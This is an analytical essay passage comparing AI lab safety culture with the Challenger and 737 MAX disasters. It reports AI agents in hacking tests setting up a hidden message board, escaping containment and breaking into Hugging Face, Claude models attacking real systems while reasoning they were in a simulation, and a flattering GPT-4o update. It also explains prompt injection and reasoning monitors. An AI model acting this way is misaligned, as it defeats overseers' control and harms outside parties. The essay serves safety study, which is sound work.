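Hendrycks and colleagues accept Perrow's claim that complex systems will have accidents, as well as the claim from the Berkeley research on high-reliability organisations that a strong safety culture can prevent catastrophes. The two claims are compatible if a lab can stop an accident from spreading, but tight coupling makes that difficult. They recommend loose coupling, though they also point out that anyone could copy a leaked model. They also recommend redundancy, but don't discuss Perrow's warning that backups can make a system more dangerous.

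Another difficulty is that high-reliability organisations know their technology almost completely, as Dulac and colleagues observed, while Hendrycks and colleagues themselves insist that AI developers do not. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the practices of such organisations are "not a panacea" and that labs will have to go beyond them.

### Four mechanisms in AI labs

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) applied Vaughan's theory directly to AI labs, which they believe nobody had done at length before. They compare Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and identify four mechanisms that led to the disasters: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They claim that all four are now at work in AI labs.

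Production pressure comes from competition among a few labs and from the rivalry between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues argue that staff come to see safety tests as friction, and that anyone urging caution now carries the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers did. The pressure is plausible, but there is little evidence that the burden of proof has reversed. The works they cite for this include a 2014 book on superintelligence and a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race. They provide no record of a lab's release decision to compare with the Challenger teleconference.

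False assurance means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Barkett and colleagues see it in the labs' reliance on test scores and the record of earlier models, because each generation that does no visible harm makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. Mulloy reasoned the same way about his "experience base", but with more justification, since one shuttle flight differed from another far less than a new model can differ from the last. Barkett and colleagues add that the danger is more than hypothetical, citing OpenAI's report on the July 2026 Hugging Face incident.

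Their case for structural secrecy is weaker. They argue that safety teams, product teams and leaders have different information and incentives, so warnings may not reach the people who decide. As evidence, they cite safety researchers who resigned publicly and said that their companies put products first. But one of them, Jan Leike, was an OpenAI executive and its head of alignment, which is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Because he was so senior, OpenAI's leaders probably knew his views. If they heard the warning and chose otherwise, Perrow's explanation of power fits better than Vaughan's explanation of structural secrecy.

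Barkett and colleagues use the 737 MAX as their main example of the erosion of oversight. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down. During development, Boeing gave the software more authority and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers overruled their own engineers when they objected. The two crashes killed 346 people. Barkett and colleagues see the same self-certification in AI, where labs write, apply and enforce their own safety policies. The comparison is fair, but "erosion" is the wrong word because AI labs have had little outside oversight from the start, whereas the FAA gave away powers it had once used.

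### Their remedies

Because normalization works through rule-following, Barkett and colleagues doubt that adding rules will be enough. They want a lab's safety staff to report outside the chain of managers responsible for release dates, and to have the power to halt a release even if those managers object. The chief risk officer in the 2023 story lacked that power. They also want the lab to report its safety findings to outsiders. Before each release, staff would carry out a pre-mortem, in which they assume the release has ended badly and work out which decisions caused the failure.

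Hendrycks and others want labs to treat earlier releases as "precedent rather than proof" and to produce new evidence of safety for each generation of models. Staff would investigate odd behaviour instead of classifying it as a known type of risk, and managers would have to answer safety objections in writing.

Hendrycks and others propose outside evaluators who do not depend on the labs for money or access and who publish their findings. The model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents independently of the FAA. They also propose an anonymous, no-fault scheme for reporting near misses, like the one in aviation. They recommend research into how models work internally, and staged releases in which each step requires evidence of safety. Going ahead with the next stage unless someone proves a failure would repeat the reasoning behind the Challenger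 launch.

Most of these remedies are rules, and an organisation can follow rules without changing much, as NASA did with its central safety office after Challenger. A power to halt releases would be harder to reduce to a formality, because everyone could see whether the safety staff had used it and whether the release had stopped.

### Trust in unreliable outputs

In December 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger used Vaughan's term in writing about a different problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his warning that companies increasingly let models take consequential actions based on text that could contain such instructions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they relax or drop human checks, reasoning that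 "it worked last time".

This fits Vaughan's definition well. The flaw is known, computer security has long had a rule against trusting outside input, and companies break the rule because they have not yet suffered for it. The lack of harm so far is even weaker evidence of safety than NASA's 24 successful flights, since an attacker can wait for a valuable target.

But Rehberger's claim is about how companies use and supervise models. A bank could give a model too much freedom even if the lab that built it made every release decision carefully. A lab could also protect its products well against prompt injection while excusing dangerous behaviour in its own tests. The two problems overlap when labs sell or use such systems themselves, but evidence of careless use does not show how a lab decides what to train or release.

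### Objections to the analogy

Normalization of deviance requires a standard to deviate from, and AI has no mature one. Barkett and colleagues accept this and say that in a young industry, common practice becomes the baseline, so a practice can be dangerous without looking deviant. However, NASA had no mature standard for reusable boosters either, and it and Thiokol set their own no-contact rule for the O-rings. A lab's published safety policy can also provide a standard if it specifies in advance which results should stop a release. Labs revise these policies, and a looser rule may reflect either new knowledge or a lower standard, so Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether revisions follow safety findings or competitors' moves.

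AI faults are also harder to measure. Thiokol could report erosion to a thousandth of an inch, while AI researchers often disagree about whether a model's odd behaviour is a fault at all. Barkett and colleagues reply that this makes the situation worse, because people cannot correct what they cannot see. That is a good reason to worry but a poor defence of the analogy, since people cannot normalise a fault they have not recognised. A better reply is that some AI faults are plain enough to count, such as a model breaking out of its test environment. Precise measurement also did not prevent the Challenger disaster, and engineers used the measurements to argue that they still had a safety margin.

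Another problem is that Barkett and colleagues studied only failures. They picked three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often the mechanisms end in failure. Roberts admitted the opposite error in reliability research. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. If the pattern is that common, many organisations must have it for years without a disaster, and finding it in an AI lab would do little to help predict how soon a disaster might come. Barkett and colleagues also admit that the resignations and policy changes they cite could come from organisations learning under difficult conditions.

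Finally, AI labs discuss their risks much more openly than NASA did. They employ large safety teams and publish research on how their own models might fail. Barkett and colleagues answer that awareness does not help if the organisation's structure stays the same, though they concede that this is "easier to assert than to verify". The Columbia disaster supports their view, since the shuttle's final launch came more than sixteen years after the Rogers Commission published its report and seven years after Vaughan published her book.

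## Have AI labs explained away warning signs?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs of trouble or failed to act on them. OpenAI then published a detailed account of what its staff had seen and when, which makes the incident a good test of the comparison with NASA.

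### From late May to the break-in

OpenAI ran the models as agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In many training runs and tests, it did not allow them to use the internet or message one another. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who later handled the security problem did not know about the board.

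On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found that the agents were using an internal software service as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. The timeline in OpenAI's blog post does not include this decision.

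Heavy activity by the agents knocked out the software service on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents were back on the internet by another route, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and on 20 July connected it to the break-in.

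OpenAI released the blog post and the technical report on the same day, 26 August, but the post says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the report says only that they "could have". By writing "should", OpenAI concedes that staff fell short of what it expected of them, which the report leaves open. The ban on internet access was clear, but the post also promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, so staff who saw the ban broken may have had little guidance on what to do next.

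### How well Vaughan's theory fits

OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that it existed or why it mattered. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that anyone hid it from them. This is what Vaughan called structural secrecy, and it resembles the case of Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager who never received the reports of O-ring erosion.

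The July repairs fit her account too. Staff treated the outage as a weakness in one piece of software, fixed it and restarted the tests. OpenAI says nobody yet understood what the agents' messages and internet access meant for containing the models. NASA made a similar repair in 1983, replacing damaged tiles without addressing why the foam had come off.

The repeated acceptance of a known fault, which is central to Vaughan's theory, is harder to find. The advice of 27 June comes closest, but the technical report gives no reason for it, and there is no sign that anyone later used it as a precedent. In July the staff tried unsuccessfully to fix the fault rather than accept it.

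Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, reach a similar verdict after comparing incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. They call the seven weeks between the agents' first message and the July outage an "incubation period", during which warnings built up without anyone recognising them. But they treat normalization of deviance as only a hypothesis, because one episode per organisation cannot show repeated acceptance and the public record of decisions is too short. Their caution seems right. OpenAI's staff did make several decisions within the episode, but different people may have made them, and the whole sequence took about six weeks, compared with more than four years for the O-rings.

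Some OpenAI staff were already raising concerns about security practices before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne and based on five people familiar with the matter. The story followed the discovery of a recording device in an executive conference room. The complaints show that worries about security were long-standing, but they do not show that OpenAI repeatedly accepted the same fault, as NASA did.

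### Warnings that reached executives

Structural secrecy cannot explain OpenAI's response to the warnings described in The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), because those warnings reached top executives. Months before the break-in, two employees emailed the executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper had seen the emails. The employees said anonymously that OpenAI added no safeguards as a result.

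They had also correctly identified the weakness. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on the hacking tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The Chinese news site Phoenix summarised the Times report more fully in *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026). In that summary, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also said that OpenAI was improving its practices but recognised that it needed to move faster. In Phoenix's account, he did not dispute the emails. The two employees also said that colleagues had been raising concerns about testing for months, and that OpenAI had ignored them or acted too slowly each time. If so, OpenAI may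 have mishandled such warnings more often than its own accounts show.

Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, blames a "greedy company" and compares the case to the Ford Pinto. Critics in the 1970s accused Ford of weighing the cost of a safer fuel tank for that car against the cost of deaths. Vaughan rejected this kind of explanation, amoral calculation, for NASA, but the emails fit it better than her own theory because the executives heard the objection and gave the release date as their reason for going ahead.

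Even so, amoral calculation requires managers to know about the risk as well as the objection. OpenAI says it had tested the isolated environment the models ran in, and executives who trusted that environment could have put the schedule first without expecting any harm. The emails are good evidence of production pressure, but establishing amoral calculation would also require evidence of how likely the executives thought a breakout was.

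### A patch or a real change?

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. By 26 August some research had resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also began to require monitoring of models' reasoning when they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. This requirement applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. After the most severe kind of alert, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

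The 30-minute rule is more than a narrow fix, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. On the night before the Challenger launch, Robert Lund of Thiokol was instead expected to prove that launching was unsafe. The rule might have stopped the test on 27 June, but only if OpenAI had rated that alert as severe. The new power to stop runs is harder to judge, because OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, but its post does not identify these people. On the Navy's carriers, by contrast, any sailor could halt flight operations.

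In September OpenAI reported that agents had again reached the public internet without permission, the first such case since it had taken preventive steps. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an interview that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave to MIT Technology Review on the day the report came out. Chen said the known breakouts belonged to one cluster in May and June, involving the same few models and flawed testing procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. He also said the company now monitored all its training runs and had moved 5 to 10 per cent of its computing resources away from training.

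Chen may be right about the summer, but the September breakout came after the supposed fix. His explanation is somewhat like NASA's use of the term "in-family", which made new foam strikes sound like a problem the agency already understood.

OpenAI then responded differently, pausing training of its most advanced models and saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). By contrast, when foam damaged a booster in October 2002, NASA asked for a study and kept flying. Holding back a flagship model costs money and is visible to everyone, so it is stronger evidence of learning than a new rule.

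The training pause is harder to assess. OpenAI's condition for ending it depends on the company's own confidence, which outsiders cannot check.

### The dismissals

In early October, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety teams. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI. OpenAI had let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident.

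The two sides disagree about the reason for the firings. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak was told, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and denied sharing any company secrets. Wang said her offence was opening an executive's email, to which OpenAI had once given her access for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove the access, but it had not.

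OpenAI said all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their contact with METR. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including continued access for outside evaluators.

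OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals, but it has not published the details that would settle the dispute. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. They have an interest in saying so, but unexplained dismissals of people who dealt with outside investigators could easily have that effect, even if OpenAI was right. Staff with the formal power to stop a run are unlikely to use it if they fear for their jobs.

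### An odd feeling and a second explanation

OpenAI had faced a milder version of Roger Boisjoly's problem a year earlier. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update because test scores were good and users in a small trial liked it. It began to withdraw the update three days later and admitted that launching it had been the wrong decision.

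OpenAI had no test for flattery at the time, so the testers had only an impression, while the numbers were favourable. NASA had dismissed Boisjoly's judgement about soot for much the same reason. OpenAI soon made a sensible promise to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches even when nobody could measure them precisely. The company had discounted a warning, but a single bad launch, reversed within days, does not amount to an erosion of standards.

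Anthropic's explanation of its own accidents lasted longer. On 30 July 2026 it reported three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given it to them. In the worst case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount that Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation.

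In September Anthropic changed its view, concluding that the models' reasoning had been biased towards thinking they were in a simulation, which gave them a justification for continuing. Follow-up experiments supported this. One model was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added signs that it had no authorisation.

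Anthropic's first account resembles the one Thiokol engineers gave after flight 51-B, when they blamed a badly damaged O-ring on the leak check rather than on the joint. In both cases the procedure really was faulty, which made it easier to overlook a deeper fault. But Thiokol and NASA kept their explanation until Challenger was lost, while Anthropic tested its own and withdrew it within six weeks.

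### Do safety policies follow evidence or rivals?

A lab can handle one incident well and still lower its standards over several years. Barkett and colleagues therefore propose that future research examine how labs revise their written safety policies. They expect a lab that is learning to make revisions in response to new safety information, with clearer or stricter thresholds. They expect a lab that is normalizing deviance to respond to competitors' moves instead, making its policies more permissive and strengthening any clauses that let it adjust to rivals.

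Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are suitable for checking whether labs have explained away warning signs, because each sets out which safeguards the company needs as its models gain dangerous abilities. The evidence from four revisions in 2025 and early 2026 is mixed.

| Revision | Main change | Which explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Split the threshold for automated AI research in two and added one for weapons development | Learning |
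| OpenAI 2, 15 April 2025 | Allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Normalization |
| Anthropic 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Stopped requiring its current security standard to cover sophisticated insiders | Neither clearly |
| Anthropic 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause on its own if safeguards fell behind; added regular public risk reports | Both |

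OpenAI's clause is the clearest example of what Barkett and colleagues would expect from normalization, although it has conditions. Before relaxing a requirement, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic justified version 3.0 with one reason based on safety information and another based on competition. It said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued.

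The test does not cover another possible influence, the company's own release dates. OpenAI published its revision one day before it released o3. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. A company can have good reasons to settle its rules just before it needs them, but production pressure is also greatest then.

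Dates alone will not show which of the two explanations is right, because rivals release new models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a release. Researchers would need to compare the content of many revisions with the evidence each lab had at the time, and four revisions are far too few. The monitoring requirement and the 30-minute rule clearly followed safety information, but they came only after a break-in, just as NASA redesigned its booster joint after Challenger.

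A lack of disasters is no safer a guide to policy. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR examined that claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. If Anthropic relaxed its policy because there had been no disasters, it would be relying on limited capabilities, which each new model is built to extend.
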